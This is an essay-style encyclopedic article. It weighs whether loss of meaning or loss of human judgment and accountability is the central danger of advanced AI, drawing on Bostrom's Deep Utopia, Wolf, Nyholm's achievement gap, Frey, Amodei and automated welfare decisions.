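# Loss of Meaning or Loss of Human Judgment as the Central Danger of Advanced AI

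## What the two worries are and how they differ

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what people stand to lose if the technology succeeds. Some think the deepest danger is a loss of meaning, because machines will do everything worth doing. Others think it is the loss of human judgment, because machines will decide questions that people used to decide, and nobody will be accountable for the results. Both dangers can arise even if AI does what its makers want, unlike the danger that AI will escape human control.

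A benefits office can illustrate both worries. A commentary in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes an imagined caseworker who used to read every request in full. Now each file comes with an AI recommendation that applies the rules correctly. She can accept it in seconds, but to override it she has to stop, question the reasoning and defend a different decision. Over the months, she reads the supporting notes less closely. Then she receives a request from someone who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. The system recommends refusal, as the policy requires, and she accepts, although the case called for an exception.

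The worry about loss of meaning concerns the officer. If she took the job to help people through bad months, and now only clicks to confirm what the system has decided, her work may stop mattering to her, and she may be right that it no longer matters much. The worry about loss of human judgment concerns the applicant. If he asks who decided to refuse him, no one can honestly name a person who considered his case. The officer only clicked, the system followed a rule, and whoever wrote the rule had never heard of him. Finding the officer a more rewarding job might address the first worry, but it would not address the second.

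The caseworker is fictional, but people now argue about both worries in relation to real AI systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, while staff still decide each claim. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes American states spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan food-stamp applications. On meaning, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about an imagined world in which machines can do everything. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher at Munich whom Shai Tubali interviewed for *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, has a present-day example from his own seminar, where his teaching feels less meaningful to him when students read AI summaries instead of demanding texts.

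### Meaning in life

Meaning in life is what makes a life worthwhile or significant beyond being pleasant. One part of it is purpose, which is having aims that direct one's activity and seem worth the effort. In *The Meaning of Life* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, revised June 2026), Thaddeus Metz surveys the philosophical work and finds wide agreement that meaning is good for its own sake and comes in degrees. So someone who worries about loss of meaning need only claim that the benefits officer's life has less meaning once her job turns into clicking, not that it has none.

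Philosophers agree much less about where meaning comes from. Some tie it to God or a soul. Among those who do not, subjectivists hold that it depends on a person's own attitudes, so that her life has meaning, roughly, if she achieves what she seeks or does what she considers important. Critics object that a life devoted to something trivial, such as collecting a big ball of string or keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, could then count as meaningful. Objectivists hold that some activities are worth doing regardless of how anyone feels about them, and Metz gives morality, enquiry and creativity as the usual examples.

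In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2007) offers an influential mixed account, in which meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love something worthy of love and engage with it actively, by creating, protecting or promoting it. In the book of the same name, Wolf (2010) includes this last condition in the formula itself, requiring that one be able to "do something about it or with it".

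These accounts have different implications for the officer. If she still likes her job and has not noticed how little she now does, a subjectivist would find nothing missing. Wolf would find something missing, because the officer loves something worth loving but no longer does anything about it. If instead she is bored, but her clicks help the office pay the right people faster than ever, an objectivist can credit her with some meaning and Wolf cannot. On the mixed account, automation reduces meaning mainly by weakening the active condition, because it leaves the officer less to do even though helping claimants remains worthwhile and she may go on caring about it.

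Happiness is different from meaning. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is a hypothetical device that feeds its user pleasant experiences, and Metz reports that very few philosophers think a life inside it could be meaningful, however happy it might be. Wolf gives an example of meaning without happiness. She spends a depressing hour in a drab hospital room with her brother, who is irritable and in pain. The visit does not make her happier, and she does not think duty requires it, but she goes because she loves him. A survey that found people content after machines took over their work would therefore not show that their lives were still meaningful.

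Meaning is also different from income. Wolf mentions a person who loves doing crossword puzzles all day and is free to do so without limit. This person doesn't lack money, but on Wolf's account the puzzles don't give the life meaning. Another of her examples, staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume, earns nothing and can be meaningful. Meaning and income are easy to confuse because work so often supplies both. An officer who loses her job may lose her salary and a source of meaning at once, and a state that replaced the salary would make up for only the first loss.

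### Judgment, responsibility and accountability

Judgment means weighing the reasons in a particular case and deciding what to do, including recognizing when a rule should not apply. Economists such as Ajay Agrawal use the word slightly more narrowly, in contrast to prediction. SUFE's *The rise of 'judgement work' in the age of AI*, a newsletter on a Shanghai university's website, explains that AI forecasts what is likely while people decide which outcomes matter.

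Suppose a system estimates an 85 per cent chance that a claim is invalid, and suppose that refusing a valid claim is ten times as bad as paying an invalid one. If *p* is the chance that the claim is invalid, the officer should refuse only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 10, which means when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At 85 per cent, the officer should pay. The decision depends both on the system's prediction and on someone's judgment of how much worse it is to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one.

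The applicant who was in hospital needed the officer to use judgment in the fuller sense, by seeing that the rule did not suit a person who could not have met it. A better forecast would not have helped him, since the system was right that he had missed the deadline. She may also need judgment to resist suspecting someone just because a machine has flagged the case. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21 per cent of the DWP's case reviews identify a payment error, so staff who assumed an error in every case selected for review would be wrong about four times in five.

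Agency, the ability to form one's own aims and act on them effectively, is broader than judgment and connects the two worries. Metz observes that objective theories of meaning typically make meaning depend on exercising agency, though a few philosophers now argue that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning. If the usual view is right, taking decisions away from people will often take away some meaning too, but not always, because people also exercise agency in many other ways.

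Responsibility is harder to define, since the word covers both causing something and deserving praise or blame for it. Mark Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, gives the two traditional conditions for moral responsibility, which are that a person must control what she does and know what she is doing. A young child or a piece of software can cause harm without meeting these conditions. The benefits officer is a borderline case. She formally has control, because she can override any recommendation, but she knows less about each file than she once did. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Coeckelbergh also complains that people discussing AI tend to ask who is responsible for what, but not to whom they are responsible.

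Accountability, by definition, requires another party. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgment, and he may face consequences ranging from a fine to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose consequences, but if none are possible, the actor is merely providing information. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A benefits office that published a log of every AI recommendation would be transparent, but the applicant might still have nobody who was obliged to answer him.

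A forum can therefore blame a person who has judged nothing. Bovens describes a hierarchical form of accountability in which a minister or director takes all the blame for what an organisation did, at least in dealings with the outside world. A minister who resigns over wrongful refusals has answered for them without having read a single file. That arrangement is defensible because ministers have power over how their departments work. It is much less defensible to blame the officer whose name goes on the letter when her managers allow her only a few seconds per file. A tribunal could reproach her, but the decisions would be as unconsidered as before. The National recommends that a named person own the outcome of the most important decisions. This gives an applicant somebody to question, but it restores judgment only if that person has the time and information to decide differently. The same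 is true of human oversight rules, which require that a person can monitor and override an automated system.

Institutions can also be held accountable for decisions when no individual exercised judgment. South Africa's social security agency used automated vetting to decide who was eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant. A think tank and a civil society movement challenged the system in court, and the High Court found it unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed, so the ruling may not stand. Still, the court made an institution justify its automated vetting without needing to find an official who had considered each application.

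### How the two losses come apart

Loss of meaning and loss of human decisions can each occur without the other, so it matters which one we call the danger. The table gives an example of each combination. "Meaning" here is meaning for the person who does the task or used to do it.

| | Human decisions kept | Human decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | London social workers who use AI to take notes | Clerks who no longer check permit photographs because software does |
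| **Meaning lost** | Lee Sedol, who chose his own moves at Go and found that the game had lost its meaning for him | A person who places stones on the board where a Go program directs |

The London example comes from Raphaela Hyee, an economist at the OECD, whose remarks appear in Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2025). An AI note-taking system in one borough cut the time needed to prepare a report from one to two hours to 22 minutes, and social workers said they were less stressed and could focus more on clients. Hyee also described the opposite result in Austria, where a poorly designed system left staff with only the complex cases and increased their stress. That result should temper the Abu Dhabi government's claim that AI lets employees redirect about 280,000 working hours a year from routine processing to complex cases that need judgment. Khaleej Times' *'What changes on Monday morning?'* (2026)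 notes that officials did not identify the services behind the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, a day of only hard cases may be worse for the employees who decide them.

The United Arab Emirates' labour ministry is a plausible example of human judgment being lost while meaning is kept. It completed around 13 million transactions without human intervention between January and 10 December 2025, according to Gulf News' *UAE labour market*, and one of its systems checks passport details, contracts and the quality of photographs for work permits. Little meaning was probably lost, since few people can have found much of it in checking photographs, but this is an inference from the nature of the task. The worry about answerability is still as strong here as anywhere. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, describes a migrant worker who loses his legal status because a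 system cannot parse his employer's filings. He needs a person to hear his case, even though nobody's vocation has suffered.

The bottom row of the table comes entirely from the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Lee made his own decisions during the match and after it, and later said that playing had lost its meaning for him. Tubali relates that Nyholm is more interested in the DeepMind employee who sat at the board and placed AlphaGo's stones. He decided none of the moves, and nobody credits him with the victory. Nyholm expects more and more people to end up in roles like this one. The table refers only to the role, because the actual employee, Aja Huang, was a leading developer of AlphaGo and a strong amateur player, and so had a large share in the achievement in other ways.

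### Three senses of "central danger"

A writer who calls one of these losses the central danger may mean that it is the most probable, that it would be the worst if it happened, or that people should work on it first. Writers do not always say which they mean, and two who mean different things can name different dangers without contradicting each other.

Loss of judgment seems more likely than a total loss of meaning. The caseworker's lapse requires only a decent recommendation system and a busy office, whereas a world with nothing worthwhile left for people to do would require machines that can do nearly everything. Smaller losses of meaning, like Lee's, have already occurred.

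People disagree more about severity, partly because the two losses spread differently. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an AI agent's can affect thousands before anyone notices. They cite Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposed debts. A general loss of meaning would reach even people whom every such system had treated correctly.

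Which danger to work on first depends on how probable each one is, how much harm it would do, and how much the work could reduce the risk. In an example with invented numbers, one danger has a 60 per cent chance of happening and would do 1 unit of harm, and another has a 5 per cent chance and would do 10. The first has the larger expected harm, 0.6 units against 0.5. But if a year's effort could cut the first risk by a tenth or the second by half, it would prevent 0.06 units of expected harm in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the less probable danger should come first. Timing can also change the order. If officers lose the habit of questioning recommendations within a few years and find it hard to recover, work on judgment may have to start now even if a loss of meaning would be the greater harm.

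## The case that loss of meaning is the deeper danger

People worried about life after work long before AI existed. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week within a hundred years. The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI* describes his fear that people might find the leisure harder to adjust to than anything before it. He called the question of how to use leisure humanity's "permanent problem".

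Writers on AI extend the worry from paid work to almost everything people do. No single writer puts the argument in exactly this form, but it combines what several of them hold:

1. Much of what gives a life meaning depends on a person's own effort making a difference to something that matters.
2. Sufficiently capable AI would remove that difference, because the same results would come about as well or better without the person.
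3. Wealth and safety would not restore it, because a person can receive both without doing anything.
4. So much of the meaning in people's lives would disappear even if AI were safe, well governed and generous to everyone.

Someone might call loss of meaning the deeper danger because improving an AI system cannot cure redundancy, the condition in which nobody needs human effort to get the results people want. If a benefits system wrongly refuses people, its managers can improve it or give applicants a better appeal. But a better system makes the benefits officer more redundant. The claim is therefore about how bad the loss would be and how hard it would be to repair, and it implies nothing about how likely the loss is.

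Whether AI would stop people from making a difference depends on what "making a difference" means. If it only means causing a good result, a surgeon could still do so by operating in a world of better robot surgeons. She could not if the result must also be one that would not have happened without her. But by that stricter definition, a surgeon already makes no difference when she saves a patient whom a colleague would have saved just as well. She still did something that mattered, and few people would call her work meaningless.

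A defender of the argument can reply that the colleague's time is scarce. When the surgeon operates, he is free to treat someone else, so at least one person is better off because of her work. Once machines can treat everybody, her work no longer allows an extra patient to be treated, and a patient who lets her operate may be doing her a favour.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with the utopias of earlier literature, which Bostrom calls shallow. Their inhabitants face scarcity and sickness but handle them better, so they still have plenty to do.

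In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the jobs. Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture, in which upbringing and customs teach people to live well through pursuits such as the arts, sport, nature and conversation. He offers historical precedents for it and considers shallow redundancy a "relatively superficial" problem. A nurse who no longer has a job can still train for a race, learn Greek or bring up a child, and she still has to make the effort herself to get fit or learn Greek.

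Under deep redundancy, the nurse no longer needs to make the effort there either. In Bostrom's examples, tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, and AI edits new knowledge and skills directly into their brains. He adds that a machine might soothe and teach a child better than the child's own parents could. The nurse can still go running, but not to get fit, because she would be equally fit if she stayed in bed. Deep redundancy removes people's practical reasons for doing things they can still do.

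Deep redundancy also requires much more technology than shallow redundancy. Machines could replace every benefits officer even if no one knew how to teach someone Greek by editing their brain. Bostrom's solved world requires both superintelligence and the ability to reshape human nature at will, so evidence that AI is taking over office work is not evidence that deep redundancy is close.

Bostrom is fairly optimistic about life even in that world. He gives five reasons, each meant to hold if the earlier ones fail to satisfy. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now. Their experience could be richer, with their minds fully absorbed in beauty or understanding. They could also be active, doing things for the sake of doing them. They could have what he calls artificial purpose, pursuing challenges that they or an AI set up to give them something to strive for. Finally, some purposes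 would survive because of other people's wishes and traditions. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her funeral, a machine cannot fulfill her wish, even if it has a better voice.

Most of these goods are distinct from meaning, as Bostrom acknowledges. He treats whether life would still be interesting, fulfilling and rich as a separate question from whether it would have meaning. In the interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, he stresses that meaning is only one of the values the book considers, and that giving up half of one's waking hours to a job one does not believe in is itself sad. So he could grant that utopians would have less meaning and still expect their lives to be better than ours.

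Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these values against each other. If the goods in a life add up, enough pleasure could make up for any shortage of meaning, but not if a good life needs some minimum of meaning. Bostrom's optimism depends on which view is right, and he does not defend an answer. Other reviewers were harsher. One, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, objects that after a long build-up Bostrom runs out of time on page 427 with the main question still open.

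Bostrom asks about loss of meaning because he wants to know what problem would remain after success. He does not think it is the disaster to expect, and his recent interviews confirm this. Asked in 2026 where action was most urgent, in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he named alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue human values, and said that the risk remained considerable. He then named weapons, surveillance, the sharing of economic gains and AI propaganda. He also said that many people base their self-esteem on contributing or caring for others and would lose the ability to do so if AI surpassed them at everything, but he did not list this among the priorities.

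Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also suggests that he does not see a successful outcome as itself the great danger. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he weighs the chance of catastrophe against the lives lost while waiting for medical breakthroughs, and under some assumptions he favours developing advanced AI faster and then pausing before full deployment.

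### The achievement gap

Sven Nyholm thinks people are already losing meaning to AI, even without superintelligence. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), he and John Danaher, a philosopher of technology at the University of Galway, called one form of this loss an "achievement gap". It exists when something good happens but no person deserves credit for it, because a machine did the demanding part.

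The idea depends on what counts as an achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that the activity must mainly meet two conditions. It must be difficult, and it must competently cause the result, which requires the person to understand well enough how her actions produce it. Buying a winning lottery ticket fails both conditions. So does placing stones for AlphaGo, since anyone can put a stone where a screen shows without knowing why the move is good. On an account like this, achievement comes in degrees, so a person can lose only part of it.

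Tubali describes a more recent example from Nyholm, that of the artist Boris Eldagsen, who won a prize at the Sony World Photography competition in 2023 and turned it down, revealing that he had made the picture with generative AI. Eldagsen argued that people who use such systems deserve no credit as photographers and suggested calling them "promptographers". Nyholm makes a similar point about poetry. If someone signs a poem that a language model wrote, the poem may be excellent, but we can't tell from it whether the signer can write one.

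He also adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Searle used it to argue that a computer can manipulate symbols without understanding them. In Nyholm's version, the man passes the messages to a chatbot instead. The man then understands no more than the program does, and if the replies are good, it is hard to see whom to praise.

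Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the counterpart of the responsibility gap, and both can apply to the benefits officer. If she approves a hundred correct recommendations without reading the files, she deserves little credit for the people who were paid on time, because she lacked control and knowledge. For the same reason, she may deserve little blame if the next recommendation is wrong. Giving her real control over her decisions could narrow both gaps.

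Tools have always done part of the demanding work, though, and nobody thinks a telescope deprives an astronomer of her discoveries. She still has to decide where to look and work out what she has seen. A person's achievement shrinks when the part left to her is neither difficult nor something she understands. But someone who directs AI systems on a large engineering project may face harder problems than any she met when she did all the work herself. Whether automation reduces achievement overall therefore depends on whether people can keep finding harder work as machines take over the easier work, and in what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, no harder work is left for them.

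Nyholm thinks AI's effect on meaning depends on which activities it takes over. It threatens meaning if it takes over the activities people find meaningful and leaves them the others, and it adds to meaning if it takes over the meaningless ones. But he thinks people are already handing over some activities they found meaningful and getting nothing equivalent in return, and that they will lose something essential unless they resist.

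### Ikigai risk and Frey's doubt

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls the loss of meaning "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines it as the risk that people survive in safety and comfort but lose their purpose because AI surpasses them at every meaningful activity. The paper distinguishes this from the risks of extinction and of suffering on an enormous scale. People might respond by creating artificial limits that keep human effort relevant, or by finding new purposes in working with AI, but the paper questions whether deliberately preserved meaning would satisfy anyone.

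The risk has its own name, but that does not make it the main one. Grey and Segerie discuss it only in an optional note in a long survey of other dangers. Yampolskiy has repeatedly put the chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity at more than 99 per cent, so in his view people will probably not survive to face ikigai risk.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, considers a nearer future in *İnsanlık yapay zekâ sonrası yeni anlam kaynakları bulabilecek mi?* ("Will humanity be able to find new sources of meaning after AI?"), a newspaper article also published in English as *Life Matters* (2026). He starts from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a few engineers supervise the machines while the state feeds and houses everyone else, who have nothing to do. Frey thinks we cannot know whether AI will make so much of the workforce redundant, but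 he disputes the assumption that, if it does, people will naturally find new sources of meaning.

He first separates happiness from meaning. Automation should make people richer on average, and richer people report more satisfaction with their lives, so keeping people happy is mainly a matter of sharing the money. Reported meaning and purpose do not rise with income in the same way. Work also gives people structure, belonging, status and a sense of contributing, which a government cannot easily provide. Frey adds that unemployment damages mental health even when people's incomes are fully replaced, although the unemployed people in these studies live among neighbours who still have jobs.

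Frey also argues that AI does not have to be better than a person to weaken her sense of purpose, because an employer may replace her with something adequate and cheaper. AI could also take up her free time. Artificial companions require nothing from their users, and entertainment is easy, so both could draw people away from the demanding things that tend to give life meaning, such as raising a child or mastering a craft. People often choose convenience even when they know the alternative is better for them. Face-to-face contact has declined across rich countries, and although Frey does not blame AI for this, he sees it as a sign that easier digital contact doesn't reliably bring people closer.

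Frey and Bostrom disagree less than they may seem to. Bostrom says societies would have to build a leisure culture, and Frey says one will not develop on its own. But Frey gives a reason to doubt that shallow redundancy is a superficial problem. A society can have the technology to live well without work and still fail to develop the habits, clubs and schools that such a life needs, especially if companies earn more from people who stay at home with a screen. Frey's argument is the most relevant to the near future. But governments could do something about such a failure of institutions, so his argument supports the idea that no amount of good policy could prevent the loss of meaning less than Bostrom's does.

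Neither of them claims that loss of meaning would be the worst danger AI poses. Claims that strong are easier to find in popular writing. The AI Philosopher, a newsletter, attacks Bostrom for suggesting that children and healthy, well-off retired people show how good life without work can be. Its author replies that children can play only because adults work, and that retired people have already contributed. He thinks a world of idle abundance would be a world of freeloaders, and that only what one earns has value in life.

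The point about children and retired people is fair, but the charge of freeloading does not apply in Bostrom's world. Freeloading is objectionable because somebody else has to do the freeloader's share. If machines do everything and are not harmed by it, no one has to. The claim about earning is also too strong, because parents' love for a newborn is valuable even though the child has done nothing to earn it. The weaker claim, that people need some opportunity to contribute, is much more plausible, and it is all the numbered argument requires.

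### Games and chosen difficulty

People already choose to do difficult things that nobody needs them to do. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid the easiest way of getting it there, because without them she couldn't play golf. Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need, and concludes that its inhabitants would have nothing left to do except play games. Someone who liked carpentry could still build a house by hand, but he would be playing a game, since he could have had the house by pressing a button.

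If Suits is right, AI cannot take this kind of activity away. A machine that puts the ball in the hole for the golfer has not played golf for her. Bostrom tells Raskin much the same in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. As a boy he and his friends invented a new game almost every day, and he thinks people may all become "like children again". AI could help invent the games, but people would have to play them themselves. Even The AI Philosopher supplies evidence for this view by observing that cheat codes soon spoil a video game. Players who refuse to use them care about the difficulty, even though winning changes nothing outside the game.

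Danaher gives the most developed defence of such a life in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts much of the argument about meaning. He thinks automation threatens to break the link between what people do and what happens in the world, and could make them passive recipients of what machines provide. Some writers propose that people keep up by merging with technology, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games in a broad sense, including crafts, sports and invented worlds. They could still develop skills, form friendships and achieve things.

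He has a strong case on Bradford's account of achievement, because she does not require the result to be valuable apart from the effort. Climbing a mountain by a dangerous route is an achievement even if a cable car runs to the top. A society of serious players would therefore have plenty of achievements, but it might still have too little meaning if, as some think, meaning requires contributing to something good. Wolf, for example, denies that crossword puzzles, however hard, give meaning to a life spent solving them.

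Suits saw the difficulty too. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians learn that they have only been playing games and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than computer-made ones, and that scientists must solve again the problems they have already solved. Although this story is not evidence, it illustrates that a defender of games has to show people can care enough to keep playing while knowing that nothing outside the game depends on their efforts. Weekend golfers do, but it is less clear that they would if nothing they did during the week mattered either.

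### Relationships and appreciation

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, and much less from economic labour. This challenges premise 2. When Wolf visits her brother in hospital, the good result is that his sister came, which no machine can bring about without her. If most meaning is of this kind, even a superintelligence would leave most of it intact.

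Defenders of the argument can answer that relationships consist partly of practical help. A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort his son is doing something useful as well as showing his love. If a machine could comfort the boy faster, the father might stay in bed, and over the years he might know his son less well. He could still get up, but then his son would get worse care for the sake of the relationship. Frey worries that artificial companions may lead people to make the easier choice without ever deciding that they want to be less close. Neglect would then endanger their relationships, even though no machine could have those relationships for them.

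Bostrom suggests another source of meaning that would survive redundancy. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail one of Metz's tests for a meaningful life, that it be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. But people could still be virtuous and love and appreciate the good things around them, and they would have better opportunities to do so than they have now. Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough, and he develops his own theory that a meaningful life does not require producing anything good.

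The suggestion has some intuitive support. An old woman who can no longer do much, but who takes a deep interest in her garden and her grandchildren, doesn't seem to lead a meaningless life. Some of that meaning may come from the decades in which she planted the garden and raised the grandchildren's parents, though, and people born into a solved world would have only the appreciation. Hammerton finds Bostrom's theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom has shown that at least one reasonable theory does not imply a loss of meaning. That is enough to reject the claim that the loss is inevitable, but it gives people who side with Metz or Wolf no reason yet to change their minds.

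### People who were never the best

Amodei's better-known objection in the 2024 essay is that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this does not seem to bother them much. He thinks people could still spend years on a difficult project even if an AI could do it better and nobody would pay for the result. *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness*, a column on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site, calls the opposite view the winner-takes-all fallacy. The columnist has run marathons without expecting to win or to outrun a machine. Go is still immensely popular ten years after an AI defeated Lee Sedol.

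These examples show that meaning doesn't require being the best, but the numbered argument is about being needed, and a person can be needed without being the best. A village baker may be mediocre by world standards, but her neighbours depend on her because the world's best bakers live elsewhere and can only bake so many loaves. Scarcity of talent has always given ordinary people something useful to do. Software is different, because its owner can run as many copies as there are computers to run them on. If machines could bake the village's bread just as well and more cheaply, the baker would no longer be needed, even if her standing among bakers hadn't changed.

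The marathon is a better example for Amodei, since nobody needed the columnist to run it. It shows that some activities can be meaningful without being useful. Frey agrees about chess, cooking and music, and expects people to value live human performance even after machines surpass it. He thinks this doesn't hold when people got their meaning from professional prestige or from doing a job that somebody had to do. Back-office accounting, unlike chess, was never a game, and few accountants will keep a company's books for pleasure once software does it.

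Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay mostly about other dangers. He still thinks that people can have purpose without being the best, and can find it in stories and projects they love. But he adds that society would have to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, and concedes that it might handle this badly. The concession is more telling because he sells the technology and so has an interest in the reassuring view. His view is close to that of Frey, who also thinks that people could find meaning without being useful and doubts only that they will do so without help.

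### Work as a poor source of meaning

If many people get little meaning from their jobs, losing those jobs might do them little harm. Danaher goes further, arguing in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers have too much power over their employees' lives and jobs are increasingly insecure. He therefore welcomes the automation of work, but worries about machines taking over activities outside it.

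*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), by the economist Daniel Susskind, supports the first part of this objection. Susskind reviews the theoretical and empirical literature and finds that the relationship between work and meaning is far less clear than people commonly suppose. It varies a great deal among workers today and has varied over time. People who make the argument about meaning therefore cannot assume that everyone who loses a job also loses a source of meaning.

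But the same variation means that some people get a great deal of meaning from their work, and an average may not show what happens to them. Susskind also warns that AI may erode the meaning of jobs that remain, as it could for the benefits officer. People in that position would lose meaning without gaining free time to look for it elsewhere.

The objection has no force against deep redundancy, because someone who dislikes her job may find meaning in her children, her garden or her studies, and in Bostrom's solved world none of these would need her effort either. The objection is much stronger against shallow redundancy, where automation would free some people from tedious work and take from others the work they loved. If both groups received the same basic income, a warehouse worker who had hated his shifts might be much better off, while a devoted teacher might not be.

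## The case that loss of judgment and accountability is the greater danger

A devoted teacher who loses her job to software may lose much of the meaning in her life, and her pupils may lose a person who can judge their cases and be held accountable. Suppose the software decides which children repeat a year, and it holds back a girl who was ill for most of the spring. Her parents want her case reviewed by someone who understands it and has the power to change the decision. If the decision was wrong, they also want to know who will answer for it. Paying the teacher a generous basic income would not give the parents either of these things.

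People who think the loss of judgment and accountability is the greater danger expect humans to lose the skill of judging and the authority to decide, and they expect that nobody will answer for the outcomes. Each of these losses can happen without the others. A retired judge still has the skill but no longer has the authority. An official may have full authority to overrule a machine but no longer be able to tell when she should. A minister may answer in parliament for decisions that no person made. The losses also need different remedies. Training can restore an official's skill, but she still needs permission and time to disagree with the machine.

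One reason to rank these losses above a loss of meaning is that people need judgment and authority to repair almost anything else. If citizens found their lives empty after automation, they could change the schools, the working week or the tax system, but only if they still understood and controlled those institutions. Judgment and authority also depend on meaning to some extent, because people who no longer care about anything are unlikely to defend their right to decide.

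### Losing the skill

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how a workforce can lose an ability. A firm adopts an AI system because it saves time. Its staff then do less of the task themselves and get worse at it, which makes them rely on the system more. If the firm stops hiring people to do the task by hand, newcomers never learn it. Krook adds that people who work with generative AI spend less effort recalling and combining ideas, and more on reviewing its output.

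Reviewing depends on the other tasks, though it may sound more senior. A benefits officer who has never worked through a file from beginning to end has little to compare a recommendation with. How quickly people lose such abilities has to be tested by experiment.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* describes a moral version of the loss. Judgment draws on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, and people who replace it with calculation may come to assume that whatever the calculation produces is right. The officer might stop asking whether it is fair to refuse a man who was in hospital, and ask only whether the system applied the deadline correctly. The office's performance measures would not reveal the change, because by those measures she would be making fewer mistakes.

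Losing a skill matters when a society still expects people to catch machines' errors or decide what machines should aim for. Otherwise, the loss is often harmless. Few people mind, for example, that hardly anyone can shoe a horse now.

### Losing the authority

In a 2026 column for the Indian newspaper DT Next, Thakur, a professor of public policy in Bengaluru, calls one form of this loss "decision poverty", the gradual erosion of people's opportunities to make judgments that have consequences. People keep their jobs and are reasonably paid, but a financial analyst who used to construct investment scenarios now reviews ones generated by a machine. The machine's recommendation becomes the default, so disagreeing with it takes more effort than agreeing. Managers then redesign the work on the assumption that the machine is usually right. The analyst remains accountable for the result, although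 she did not choose the criteria or the data behind it.

Thakur expects places that have invested heavily in education to suffer early. His example is the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where the enrolment ratio in higher education is 52.3 per cent and the capital, Chennai, has 305 centres that do skilled work for global companies. Such an economy depends on the kind of analysis and drafting that AI now does cheaply.

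He offers little evidence that people have already lost many decisions. He cites an International Labour Organization estimate that one in four workers is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but exposure includes cases in which AI helps people decide better. Many employees also had few consequential decisions to lose. The idea is still useful because unemployment figures would not show this loss, since an analyst with nothing left to decide still counts as employed.

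Krook takes the worry much further by imagining an artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks, that acts in everyone's best interests. People would hand over more and more decisions, because deciding for themselves would leave them worse off. Institutions would then start to prefer the machine's decisions, and people who still wanted to make their own would meet resistance. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court transfers an adult's decisions to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, while she was still giving complicated performances on world tours. Her father controlled her money and daily schedule.

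Krook also argues that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy, citing slave owners who claimed that their slaves were happy. The comparison is weak because a slave owner uses his power for his own benefit, while Krook's machine works for the people it directs. People also often accept a little less control in return for something they value. For example, a diabetic who lets a pump set her insulin dose may feel freer than before.

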